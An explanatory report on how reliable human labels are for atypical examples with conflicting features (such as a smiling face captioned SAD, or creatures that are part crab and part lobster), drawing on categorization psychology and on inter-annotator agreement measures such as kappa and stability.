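# How reliable are human judgments on atypical examples whose features conflict?

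## What counts as a reliable judgment when familiar cues disagree

A feature-conflicting example is an input in which features that usually occur together point to different labels. One such input is a photograph of a smiling face with the word SAD across it. In most pictures that pair a face with a word about mood, the two match, so someone sorting the pictures into "happy" and "sad" can go by either without noticing which. Here the smile points to "happy" and the word to "sad", so the person has to decide which feature should determine the label.

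What counts as a reliable judgment when cues disagree depends on what the labels are for. Psychologists who study pictures with conflicting cues settle this by telling people which cue to judge. Kuehne, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Modulation of Emotional Conflict Processing by High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (HD-TDCS)*, put the German words for happiness, sadness and neutral across photographs of faces and told 18 volunteers to name the expression and ignore the word. The volunteers had one second per picture. In the session without brain stimulation, they answered about 3 of 108 pictures wrongly, and another six or seven answers came too early or too late to count. Over both sessions, they took an average of 712 milliseconds when face and word conflicted and 675 when they matched, and they made more errors on the conflicting pictures. Ye, Qiao and colleagues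 (2026), in *Altered Inhibitory Control Across Subclinical Depression and Major Depressive Disorder*, found a longer delay in 36 healthy adults who chose among four emotions, with averages of 1,013 and 949 milliseconds. So when people know which cue counts, conflict slows them a little and causes a few mistakes.

*In the here and now*, a study of depression, used the opposite instruction. Its participants judged the word and ignored the face, so the correct answer for "miserable" on a happy face was negative. The intended label is the answer that whoever wrote the example or set the task has in mind, and the two studies had opposite intended labels for much the same picture. Neither instruction helps to determine how the person in the photograph actually feels, because the person may be smiling for the camera, and whoever added the word may know the person's real mood or may be joking.

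Dataset builders and AI trainers ask people to judge pictures with conflicting cues because ordinary pictures cannot show what a model has learned. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, an image collection for testing AI systems. In its labelled part, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face carries the word SAD, so a model that relies on the text gives the same answers as one that relies on the face. A person's label on a picture where the word and the face conflict can separate the two models. Builders of contrast sets (small expert edits of a test example, most of which change its correct label) rely on human answers in the same way.

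If the task is to recognise expressions, the correlation between the word and the label in that collection is spurious, meaning that it holds in the data at hand but is not part of what the label means. If the task is to read text, the correlation between the smile and the label is the spurious one. The usual measure of how well a cue predicts a category is cue validity, which Rosch and Mervis (1975) give in *Family Resemblances* as the cue's frequency in that category divided by its total frequency over all the relevant categories. In the labelled pictures, the smile and the word HAPPY both have a cue validity of 1 for "happy", so the statistics do not determine which task is meant.

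People rarely have to categorize everyday objects whose features conflict. Rosch and Mervis argued that natural categories of concrete objects form around features that tend to occur together in the world, so the items with the most features of their own category also have the fewest features of neighbouring categories. If they are right, people will have built most sharply conflicting examples on purpose, and those who label them will have had little practice with such cases.

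### Rare, atypical and borderline examples

An example can be unusual without having features that conflict. A smiling face with one blue eye and one brown is rare, but its mood is just as easy to label because eye colour has no bearing on mood.

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Penguins are atypical birds, and *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) recounts that most people find a robin a better example. People are also more willing to generalize a new fact to all birds when it is about robins than when it is about penguins. A penguin's flippers and swimming weakly suggest another category, but people who know what a penguin is have already learned that it is a bird.

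A borderline item is one whose membership in the category is in doubt, and that doubt can arise without any conflict between features. Lupyan describes an experiment by Alxatib and Pelletier that involved only one feature, height. People looked at a line-up and judged a man of middling height; 45% agreed that he was both tall and not tall, and 54% agreed that he was neither.

Conflict and doubt can occur together. Rosch and Mervis used lists of twenty fruits and twenty vegetables, ordered from the best example to the worst, and the tomato is on both, nineteenth among the fruits and twelfth among the vegetables. People are unsure how to classify it because it has seeds like a fruit but is cooked like a vegetable. The smiling face marked SAD also has conflicting cues, but the instruction to judge the face leaves no doubt about the answer. A study that finds poor judgments on conflicting examples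 therefore has to show that the conflict caused them, since the examples may also have been borderline.

### Agreement, stability and the intended label

Content analysts, who employ people to code newspaper articles and similar material, have long divided reliability into three parts, which Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, calls stability, replicability and accuracy. Stability is how consistently one person gives the same item the same label on different occasions. Replicability, or agreement, is how consistently different people, working separately, give the same item the same label. Accuracy is how closely labels match a trusted standard. Krippendorff considers accuracy the strongest evidence of the three but notes that standards are rarely available, which is why Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*,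 tell researchers to test agreement. Examples constructed to have conflicting features are unusual because the intended label can serve as the standard, though that label may itself be wrong.

Suppose a picture shows a happy face with the word "sad" written on it. The task owner wants annotators (people who assign labels to examples, often for pay) to report the word, but the instructions say only "label the mood". Ten annotators look at the face and answer "happy", and a month later they all give the same answer. Agreement and stability are perfect, but every label is wrong. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare such annotators to witnesses who "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may inflate agreement for the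 wrong reasons. On a conflicting example, the superficial judgment is often the one the example was designed to expose.

If five of the ten annotators always go by the face and the other five always go by the word, each annotator is perfectly stable, but only 20 of the 45 possible pairs agree. Agreement without stability is harder to produce, but a change of context could do it. All ten might go by the face on Monday, spend the week transcribing signs, and go by the word on Friday. Context does shift judgments in this way. Lupyan cites the finding that people judge grey as closer to white when the subject is hair and closer to black when it is clouds.

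If every answer matches the intended label, annotators also agree with each other and give the same answers when they label the items again. But a majority can match the intended label even when agreement and stability are low. Suppose each of 101 annotators chooses between two labels and picks the intended one with probability 0.6, independently each time. The majority vote then matches the intended label about 98% of the time, but any two annotators agree on only 52% of items (0.6² + 0.4²), and each annotator repeats their own answer just as rarely. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the majority is usually wrong, and adding annotators makes a wrong majority more likely.

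Researchers seldom measure stability. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it. They also had 16 crowd workers label 200 texts from four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another's 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary text would probably give higher figures. On these texts, a worker's own earlier label was only a slightly better guide to the later one than another worker's label.

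A person can also be consistent about one part of a judgment and inconsistent about another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The second time, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments' functions different names.

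A few studies check all three senses at once. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Besides agreement between annotators, the study reports how far ratings moved when the same pair was shown again in reverse order (0.21 to 0.33 points on average) and how annotators did on "catch items", pairs of identical responses for which the right answer is obvious. Catch items are a good test of attention but a weak test of whether annotators understand the task as the researchers intended, because identical responses contain no conflict that could reveal a different understanding.

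### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who label at random will still agree on some items. Kappa, the score that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. Take two annotators who answer yes or no on 100 items and agree on 80. If each says yes half the time, they would both say yes by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 of the items and both say no on the same share, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each says yes 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

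| Each annotator says yes to | Both yes | Both no | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90 items | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The score in the lower row is negative because the two annotators each said no to ten items but never to the same one. If "no" means "the word does not match the face", they never agreed that a picture was conflicting. The 80% agreement came entirely from pictures that both took to be ordinary.

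The effect appears in real data. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* compares two sets of 46 cases in which a pair of rheumatologists judged whether a disease had progressed. The pair agreed on 38 of the 46 cases in each set. Kappa was 0.63 in the set where they saw progression in 37% of cases and lower in the set where they saw it in 80%.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If a test set contains only smiling faces marked SAD and people are told to judge the face, nearly every answer will be "happy". Artstein and Poesio show that when 95% of labels are of one kind, chance agreement is 90.5%, so annotators who agree on 90% of the items score below zero. In a set like this, the low score is no sign of confusion, because nearly all the items call for the same label. James discusses Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is steadier when one label dominates. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater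 Reliability Assessment* (2002) describes an older proposal to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, which would give 89% for yes and zero for no in the lower row of the table.

None of these formulas helps if conflicting items are a small part of a large collection and the researcher reports only one score for the whole. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures contain a conflict, and two annotators agree on 98% of the others. Their overall agreement is about 97% if they agree on half of the conflicting pictures and about 98% if they agree on all of them. Readers can tell how reliable the judgments on conflicting items are only if those items are scored separately.

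### Where a wrong label comes from

An annotator's answer can differ from the intended label for at least five reasons, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that the annotator made an error.

The annotator may have slipped. Most of the few wrong key presses that Kuehne and colleagues recorded under a one-second limit were probably slips, and a second attempt without the limit would remove many of them.

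The annotator may instead have lacked information. For example, the instructions may not have specified whether to judge by the face or the word, or a thumbnail may have cut off the mouth. If so, the answer should change once the annotator has the missing information.

A vague category is different, because more information does not remove the doubt. Learning the exact height of the man in the line-up does not settle whether he is tall. In the same way, it can remain unclear whether "happy" describes a faint half-smile.

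Two people may also attach different concepts to one word, as when one uses "happy" for an expression and another for a feeling. Each will judge consistently but think the other is mistaken. Something like this may have happened in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026). For 62% of items, three experienced annotators had agreed on whether stigma was present. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two returning annotators, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have had a broader concept of stigma or may have lacked the others' practice, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations.

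Finally, the example may not show what its designer intended. For instance, the intended smile may look like a grimace, or a word may be so pale that viewers miss it. The annotators are then right about the picture, and the answer key is wrong. Near-unanimous disagreement with the designer is a reason to suspect this, though a badly worded instruction would also produce such disagreement.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to infer some of these causes from the scores. They took high stability with low agreement to suggest that people hold different but settled views, and low scores on both to suggest an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their sorting was not significantly related to the scores (p = 0.26), and they hardly agreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending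 on the task. The test was small, with 16 workers and 50 texts per task, and a larger one might support the scheme. For now, an experimenter who wants to know the cause has to change the task and test again, by allowing more time, stating which cue counts, or asking annotators what they took the picture to show.

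## What theories of categorization predict

When people disagree about how to categorize an example whose features conflict, anyone who needs a label can ask more people, ask the same people again, or rewrite the question. Which of these helps depends on how people categorize things. According to one family of theories, people judge how closely the item resembles typical members of the category. According to another, they base membership on a deeper property, such as an animal's parentage, and treat appearance only as a clue to it.

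### A threshold on similarity

Prototype theory belongs to the first family. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes a version in which people represent a category by a prototype, a set of weighted features that members typically have. To decide whether an olive is a fruit, a person works out how similar olives are to the fruit prototype and says yes if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

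Both quantities vary. One person gives sweetness more weight than another does, and a strict person demands more similarity than a lenient one. Let s be the item's average similarity to the category, t the average threshold, and σ the spread (standard deviation) of the difference between the two across people and occasions. If that variation follows a bell curve, then

chance of a yes = Φ((s − t) / σ)

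where Φ, the normal cumulative function, gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. An item two spreads above the threshold gets a yes from 98% of people, and an item one spread above gets 84%. An item exactly at the threshold gets 50%, however small the spread is. More uniform annotators would narrow the band of items on which people split, but an item in the middle of the band would still divide them evenly. Feature-conflicting examples are likely to fall in this band, because their authors replace some of a category's features with those of a neighbouring category.

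In 1907, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed a curve for the word "heap" that rises smoothly from no to yes instead of jumping in a sudden step (*Vagueness*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A curve like this explains how a penguin can be an atypical bird and still clearly a bird. Hampton (2007) argues in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that robins and penguins both lie well above the threshold, where extra similarity raises typicality but can hardly raise the share of yes answers.

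In 1998, Hampton tested the formula on published judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. One group had rated how typical each item was, and another had said whether it belonged to the category. Typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in the share of yes answers, after a correction for differences between the lists. Easy items such as "car" in the animal list strengthened this relationship, but the correlation was still 0.85 among the 324 items that received between 5% and 95% yes answers.

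Thirty-six items departed clearly from the curve, and some of them have conflicting features. Fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality predicted, and more people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Hampton attributes this to people giving more weight to appearance when they rate typicality and more weight to underlying nature when they decide membership. If he is right, a single similarity score is least adequate for some of the atypical, conflicting items this report is about.

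### Lasting differences and passing noise

Suppose 60% of people call chess a sport. Hampton points out that those 60% may firmly believe it, or that each person may be unsure and say yes six times in ten. He thinks a mixture is more likely.

The threshold model can describe a mixture of lasting differences between people and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. The lasting differences account for a share r of the variance, σ², and the noise accounts for the rest. A person's margin is their similarity minus their threshold, and they answer yes when it is positive. If the noise on two occasions is independent, r is also the correlation, across people, between the margins on those occasions.

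For an item that splits people evenly, the average margin is zero, and a person changes their answer when the margin changes sign. How often this happens follows from a little geometry. Measured in spreads, the two margins can be written as

first margin = u

second margin = r·u + √(1 − r²)·v

where u and v are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Plot u and v as a point on a plane. All directions from the centre are equally likely. One line through the centre separates yes from no on the first occasion, another does so on the second, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r), the angle whose cosine is r. The answer changes when the point falls in either of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges cover this share of the circle:

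share who change their answer = arccos(r) / π

Finch (2019), in *Number of Sign Changes*, credits the general result, for a series of any length, to a 1945 proof by Rice.

The share of people who change their answer falls from 50% when r is 0, where nobody has a settled view, to zero when r is 1. A modest amount of noise has a large effect, since 14% still change their answer when r is 0.9 and a third do when r is 0.5. A rate of 30%, about the highest that experimenters have found for everyday categories, corresponds to an r of about 0.59. The table also uses this value of r for clearer items.

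| Item's position | Say yes | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| One spread above | 84% | 73% | 83% |
| Two spreads above | 98% | 96% | 97% |

On the evenly split item, a person's earlier answer predicts their next one much better than a stranger's answer does, but on the clearest item it is hardly better.

The value of additional labels also depends on r. Asking one person twice is as informative as asking two people if r is 0, and no more informative than asking once if r is 1. At 0.59, ten labels from one person on an evenly split item provide about as much information about how the population divides as single labels from two people. Recruiting more people is more efficient, but it only makes the estimate of the division more precise. When the true share is 50%, either label is equally likely to win the majority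 among any odd number of annotators.

On the threshold model, letting people answer "maybe" should not make their judgments more consistent, because it replaces one variable threshold with two. In *Stability in Concepts and Evaluating the Truth of Generic Statements*, Hampton (2007) reports an experiment in which 58 students judged 132 items twice, two weeks apart. Students who could only answer yes or no repeated 83.2% of their answers, while those who could also answer "maybe" repeated 83.7% of their definite answers. In a smaller replication, when a student marked an item as borderline, there was only a 20% chance that they would mark it that way again.

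Similarity alone does not explain why people change their answers, since a model that computes it in a fixed way would give the same result every time. Hampton accepts this in *Concepts as Prototypes* and adds a source of randomness, most likely variation in what people retrieve from memory. The formula for changed answers describes the effects of this randomness but does not specify its cause.

### How conflicting cues combine

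So far, an item's similarity has been treated as a single number. When the item's features conflict, that number depends on how the features combine. For example, a fruit could match either an orange or a lemon on each of three features: its skin, its flavour and the tree it grew on.

If the cues are independent, each orange feature adds a fixed amount whatever the others are. For example, each could add 1, with a threshold of 1.5 and a spread of 1. If the cues interact, the effect of one depends on the others. A simple way to model this is to start from a similarity of 1 and halve it for every feature that doesn't match. With a threshold of 0.55 and a spread of 0.3, this second rule gives almost the same answers as the first for a pure orange and a pure lemon, but different answers for the hybrids.

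| Orange features | Sum | Say "orange" | Product | Say "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 93% | 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 2 | 69% | 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 0.25 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 7% | 0.125 | 8% |

If people add the cues together, changing a feature should matter most in the middle of the range, where it turns a majority into a minority, whereas if they multiply them, the first wrong feature should have the largest effect. In four experiments, Hampton (1995, *Testing the Prototype Theory of Concepts*) found that changing a feature had its greatest effect when all the other features fitted the category, as multiplication predicts. Later work suggests that features interact when people judge living things, such as creatures that are part crab and part lobster, but combine almost additively when they judge artifacts.

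The multiplying rule comes from the context model in Medin and Schaffer's (1978) *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. In this model, people store individual examples and no prototype. They compare a new item with each remembered example, multiplying the matches and mismatches, and favour the category whose examples are more similar in total. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, shows why multiplication is a natural choice. If each mismatch adds to the psychological distance between two items, and similarity falls exponentially with distance, the effects of the mismatches multiply, because e^−(a+b) = e^−a × e^−b.

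Multiplying feature similarities makes one close match count more than several partial ones. If each mismatch halves similarity, a fruit that matches one remembered orange on all three features and another on none scores 1 + 0.125 = 1.125. A fruit that matches the first on two features and the second on one scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, although the total number of matching features is the same. An annotator who once learned the right name for a hybrid should therefore tend to reuse it for similar hybrids. Annotators who have met different hybrids should keep disagreeing.

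The two rules also differ in how much the form of the question matters. For the fruit with two orange features and one lemon feature, if the cues add up, 69% of people call it an orange when asked about oranges and 31% call it a lemon when asked about lemons, which adds up to 100%. If the cues multiply, the figures are 43% and 16%, so many people would reject both names. But if people must choose between the names, and do so in proportion to similarity, as in the context model, the share choosing "orange" is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. A dataset with only these two labels would therefore show a two-thirds majority for "orange", even though only 43% of people would call the fruit an orange when asked directly.

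### When a deeper property decides

Psychological essentialism is the view that people believe each natural kind has a hidden nature, which causes its members' visible features and makes them what they are. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed it in 1989. On this view, people would judge that an animal that looks like a horse but has zebra parents is a zebra, and that its appearance is misleading.

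If people classify animals by their hidden nature, they should mostly agree and give stable answers when a description makes that nature clear, and rewording the description of an animal's appearance should make little difference. People should disagree when they don't know the hidden nature, or when they locate it in different places, such as the parents or the internal organs. Learning more about a particular animal could resolve the doubt, whereas on the threshold model an item can remain borderline even after people know everything about it.

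For some categories, people seem to attribute their doubts to ignorance. In Hampton's study of borderline answers, students chose reasons for having called items "intermediate". Ignorance made up 49% of the reasons for vegetables, fruit, fish, insects and sciences, but 8% for sports, tools and furniture. These figures show only what people believe causes their doubts, and they may be wrong.

Lance Rips's 1989 experiment provides more direct support. He told people about a birdlike creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton objects that each participant answered both questions, which may have encouraged different answers, and that participants agreed poorly on how to classify the creature. He also cites his own earlier experiment, in which participants were told that a special diet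 had made the offspring of two zebras look and behave like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra. An essentialist can reply that the others thought the diet had changed the animal's inner nature, and Hampton concedes that they may have. The result therefore counts against a simple rule that parentage determines what an animal is, but less clearly against essentialism.

The philosopher Richard Boyd offers a looser account, causal homeostasis, in which a species is a cluster of features that underlying mechanisms, such as inheritance and development, tend to keep together. No single feature is required. If people think of kinds this way, one discordant feature is a sign that the mechanisms have failed and should cast doubt on the whole classification. This fits the fruit example, where the cues interacted and the first mismatch had the largest effect.

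On this account, a severe conflict should lower agreement and lead many people to answer "neither". Their answers should also be less stable than for a normal animal, since no single feature decides the category. Of all the wording in a description, the explanation of why the features conflict should affect answers most. For example, altering a zebra's genes to make its coat brown changes its development, but dyeing the coat does not. The mechanisms that link features are weaker in artifacts (a church can become a gallery without changing shape), so their features should act more independently.

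### One word with two criteria

People may also use appearance and inner nature as two separate criteria for the same word. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman introduced the term "dual character concepts" in 2013 for words such as "scientist". Someone who runs experiments and publishes papers but does not care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but not a true scientist in another. Kevin Tobia, Newman and Knobe made a related proposal about natural kinds in 2020. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition can be water by its observable properties but not by its deeper ones.

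On the two-criteria account, an item can divide people without being near any threshold. A zebra that looks like a horse is clearly a zebra by parentage and clearly a horse by appearance. If half the annotators judge by parentage and half by appearance, they split evenly, even though each has a clear answer. When asked again, nobody changes their answer if each person keeps to one criterion, but about half do if everyone picks a criterion at random each time. The threshold model also allows anything from no change to half, so the rate of change alone cannot show which account is right.

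When people disagree because an item's features conflict, rewording the question to name one criterion can settle the disagreement. If an animal's parentage conflicts with its other features, nearly everyone should give the same answer to "Going only by its parents, is it a zebra?" People with two criteria should also accept that the animal is a zebra in one sense and not in another. People should stay divided over an item that is borderline on the named criterion, because they already agree on what to look for and differ over how much is enough.

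In his 1998 follow-up, Hampton let 20 volunteers call an item a member "only technically speaking", or say that it was technically not a member though people might loosely call it one. These options let annotators report a conflict that a yes-or-no answer would hide.

Hampton argues in *Concepts as Prototypes* that if people used different definitions, they should fall into distinct groups. He knew of no evidence for such groups but admitted that few researchers had looked. For *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) chose six categories in which earlier studies had found two groups of people. For example, people who think sports require competition tend to count chess as a sport, while those who think sports require physical effort tend not to. Sixty students judged 132 items twice, about a month apart. A statistical model assigned each student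 to a group on each occasion, based on which items they accepted.

Students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish and 19% for categories built around a goal, such as things to rescue from a burning house. The model placed 73% of the students in a different group the second time for at least one of the six categories. Verheyen and colleagues warn that the choice of categories probably inflates this figure. In any single category, 12% to 28% of the students who had changed an answer also changed group. A person's criterion can therefore change, but most students who changed an answer in a given category appear to have kept theirs.

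Telling people what a classification is for may not be enough to make them apply the same criterion each time. Hampton describes an experiment in which some people sorted items as if to decide fair import taxes or science funding, others put them where most people would expect to find them, and a third group had no stated purpose. Neither purpose made individuals more consistent than having no stated purpose. But people had to work out which features served the purpose, so the experiment did not test whether they would be more consistent if told which criterion to use.

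## Experiments with described objects and animals

Psychologists have mostly used lists of ordinary words to measure whether people agree on category judgments and repeat them later. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) showed 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. The students judged the same pairs again about a month later. They agreed with one another and repeated their answers when the item was highly typical, such as a chair as furniture, or unrelated to the category, such as a cucumber as furniture. On items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers. Later authors report that up to 30% of the students changed their answer on some items.

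Hampton notes that individuals tended to change their minds on the same items that divided the group. Even so, Hampton and Passanisi point out in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* that the students matched their own earlier answers considerably more often than they matched one another's.

The unstable items were borderline cases, but they weren't designed to have conflicting features. Bookends are doubtful furniture because it is unclear how broadly the word "furniture" applies, not because their features suggest another category. The 30% figure therefore measures how often people waver when membership is in doubt. The rate may be higher or lower for an animal with clear signs of two species.

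When researchers can't test people twice, they can take slowness and low confidence as some indication that an answer would change. Koriat and Sorka (2017) asked people the same category questions several times and found that they answered more slowly and less confidently when they gave the answer they chose less often.

People also have lasting personal versions of everyday categories. Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, describes work from the 1980s in which Lawrence Barsalou had students judge twice how typical items were of a category, such as archery of sport. A student's two sets of judgments correlated at about 0.8, while different students' judgments correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6.

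Hampton and Passanisi tested whether people differ in this way because they give different weight to the same features. Students rated how typical various items were of a category and how important various features were to it. Two students with similar views about which sports are typical were no more likely than any other pair to agree about which features of sports matter. Noise does not explain this, because the similarities between students on each task persisted when they repeated it. Hampton reports two later studies in which typicality and importance ratings were linked under certain conditions. Still, the features annotators say are important may be a poor guide to how they will label an item.

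### Part crab, part lobster

To study conflicting features, an experimenter has to control which category each feature suggests. Hampton, Storms and colleagues (2009) did this in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, using 16 pairs of similar plants or animals, such as crab and lobster, rabbit and squirrel, and grape and cherry. They told 375 students in Leuven, Belgium, that scientists had visited a remote island years after a nuclear accident and needed help deciding what kind of creature each find was.

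Each description gave three facts. For the crab and lobster pair, the creature looked and acted like one of the two animals, its eyes had a structure typically found only in one of them, and its offspring looked and acted like one of them. These facts can be combined to describe eight different creatures. Some students had to say whether the creature was a crab, and others whether it was a lobster. No student judged more than one creature from the same pair.

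The table uses crab and lobster as the illustration, but the percentages are averages over 30 plant and animal categories. (A misprint in the booklets had spoiled one pair.)

| Looks and acts like | Inner biology of | Offspring like | Accept it as a crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| crab | crab | crab | 96% |
| crab | lobster | crab | 84% |
| lobster | crab | crab | 63% |
| crab | crab | lobster | 51% |
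| lobster | lobster | crab | 30% |
| crab | lobster | lobster | 22% |
| lobster | crab | lobster | 16% |
| lobster | lobster | lobster | 12% |

Two people chosen at random give the same answer about the crab with no features changed 92% of the time. Agreement falls to 73% when only the inner biology is changed, 53% when only the appearance is changed, and 50% when only the offspring are changed, which is the lowest possible on a yes-or-no question. So one conflicting fact can divide people almost as much as the hardest borderline item would. The students judged each creature only once, so these figures measure agreement between people but not whether each person would give the same answer again.

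Changing the creature's appearance alone reduced acceptance by 33 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with strict essentialism, under which people who know the creature's inner biology and offspring should disregard its looks.

The features also interacted, as the multiplying rule predicts. Giving the creature lobster offspring reduced "crab" answers by 45 points when its other features were crab-like, but by only 18 points when its appearance and inner biology were already those of a lobster. Careless reading might have produced some of this, since 12% of answers accepted a pure lobster as a crab. To check, Hampton and colleagues looked at ten categories in which at least 90% of answers were right for both pure cases, and found much the same pattern.

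At least some students must have wanted more than one feature to fit, because the averages don't match what we would see if each student had judged by a single feature. In that case, the 37% who rejected the creature with the wrong appearance would have been judging by appearance, the 16% who rejected the one with the wrong inner biology by inner biology, and the 49% who rejected the one with the wrong offspring by offspring. These shares add up to 102%, close to the expected 100%. But about 37% should then also have accepted a creature that had only a crab's appearance, and about 49% one that had only a crab's offspring, whereas 22% and 30% did.

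This is also why some hybrids ended up as neither kind. For example, when students were asked whether the creature with a crab's appearance and inner biology but lobster offspring was a crab, 51% said yes. When other students were asked whether it was a lobster, 30% said yes. Nobody answered both questions about the same creature, but if the two groups were alike, at least 19% of people would have rejected both names. When appearance was the odd feature out, that minimum was 15%. When inner biology was the odd feature out, the two shares of yes answers added up to 100%, which surprised Hampton and colleagues.

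The proposed explanation is Boyd's causal homeostasis. The first wrong feature casts doubt on whether the creature is a crab, and also on whether it is a lobster.

As with the hybrid fruit, a forced choice between the two names would have hidden this doubt. Suppose nobody accepts both names, so that 51% accept only "crab", 30% accept only "lobster" and 19% accept neither. The 19% would have to pick one of the names, and "crab" would receive between 51% and 70% of the labels, depending on how they guessed.

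### Objects that people put to new uses

Hampton and colleagues give a medieval lighthouse in Collioure, in southern France, as a real example of an object whose features conflict. The townspeople turned it into a chapel's bell tower in the eighteenth century. For their second experiment, Hampton and colleagues invented other examples, such as a building that looks like a church and was built as a church but now serves as an art gallery. They had 320 Leuven students read about a secluded community in Eastern Europe that had adapted some of its belongings to new uses. The descriptions varied the object's appearance, original function and current function. The percentages are again averages over all the categories, of which this experiment had 31.

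| Looks like | Built as | Now used as | Accept it as a church |
|---|---|---|---|
| church | church | church | 95% |
| gallery | church | church | 84% |
| church | gallery | church | 79% |
| gallery | gallery | church | 59% |
| church | church | gallery | 41% |
| gallery | church | gallery | 30% |
| church | gallery | gallery | 11% |
| gallery | gallery | gallery | 7% |

Current use had by far the largest effect. A majority accepted an object that fitted the category only in its current use, while 41% accepted one that fitted in every way except current use. This counts against the view that an artifact's kind depends on what its maker intended, which Hampton and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Paul Bloom. They suggest the view could be repaired by treating people who use a church as a gallery as, in effect, its latest designers.

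The features of artifacts combined almost additively, and the gap between categories disappeared. For a building that looks like a church and is used as one but began as a gallery, 79% accepted "church" and 30% accepted "gallery". These add up to 109%, so presumably at least 9% of people would have accepted both. An artifact's features have only weak causal links, so a mismatch between them doesn't mean something has gone wrong, and the building can be both a church and a gallery. A forced choice would hide this too, because people who accept both labels could report only one.

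The idea that each student judged by a single feature fits these results much better than it fit the results for animals. If it were true, the rejections in the second, third and fifth rows would mean that 16% of students judged by appearance, 21% by original function and 59% by current use. When an object had only one of these features, 11%, 30% and 59% of students accepted it, respectively. So the averages could have come from students who each weighed all three features, or from three groups who each judged by a different one. Telling these apart would require examining each student's answers over many objects.

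Experiments have produced different results on how much an object's appearance affects its classification. According to Hampton and colleagues, Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson described objects in 1992 with either a normal appearance and an unusual function or the reverse. People accepted 58% of the objects with a normal appearance and an unusual function, but only 25% of those with a normal function and an unusual appearance. Appearance still mattered more when participants were told explicitly that the object did not serve its normal function. James Hampton and Claire Simmons found otherwise in two studies presented in 2003. Their 128 participants classified artifacts mainly by current function, and the small effect of appearance was not statistically significant in either study.

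The two teams may have been changing appearance by very different amounts. Hampton and Simmons gave each object the appearance of a closely related one, such as a tie that looks like a scarf. An appearance described only as "unusual" could be much further from the normal one, and there is no common scale for comparing changes in appearance with changes in function. The wording of the descriptions also strongly affects which feature seems to matter most. Before the 2009 experiment, the researchers rewrote their artifact descriptions to say that people now used the objects only occasionally and that the objects really had served their original function. In that version, a wrong appearance alone lowered acceptance from 95% to 84%.

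### What an average near the middle can hide

In a counterpart to Rips's 1989 experiment on a birdlike creature altered by chemicals, the animal changed naturally as it grew up. Young birdlike "sorps" matured into insectlike "doons", which had birdlike young of their own. People rated the sorp as more typical of a bird but more likely to be an insect. They seemed to treat the adult form as evidence of what the animal had always been.

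Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, noticed that Rips's membership ratings were close to the middle of the scale. They converted his ratings to a scale from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the kind that the animal came to resemble), with a midpoint of 5.5. After the chemical accident, the animal's average rating was about 7.1 for typicality but 4.5 for membership. The sorp's average membership rating was 5.8.

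Middling averages like these can have three causes. Everyone may share the same doubt and choose a rating near the middle. People may be divided, some sure that the animal has changed its kind and others sure that it hasn't. Or the question may be so unclear that people answer at random.

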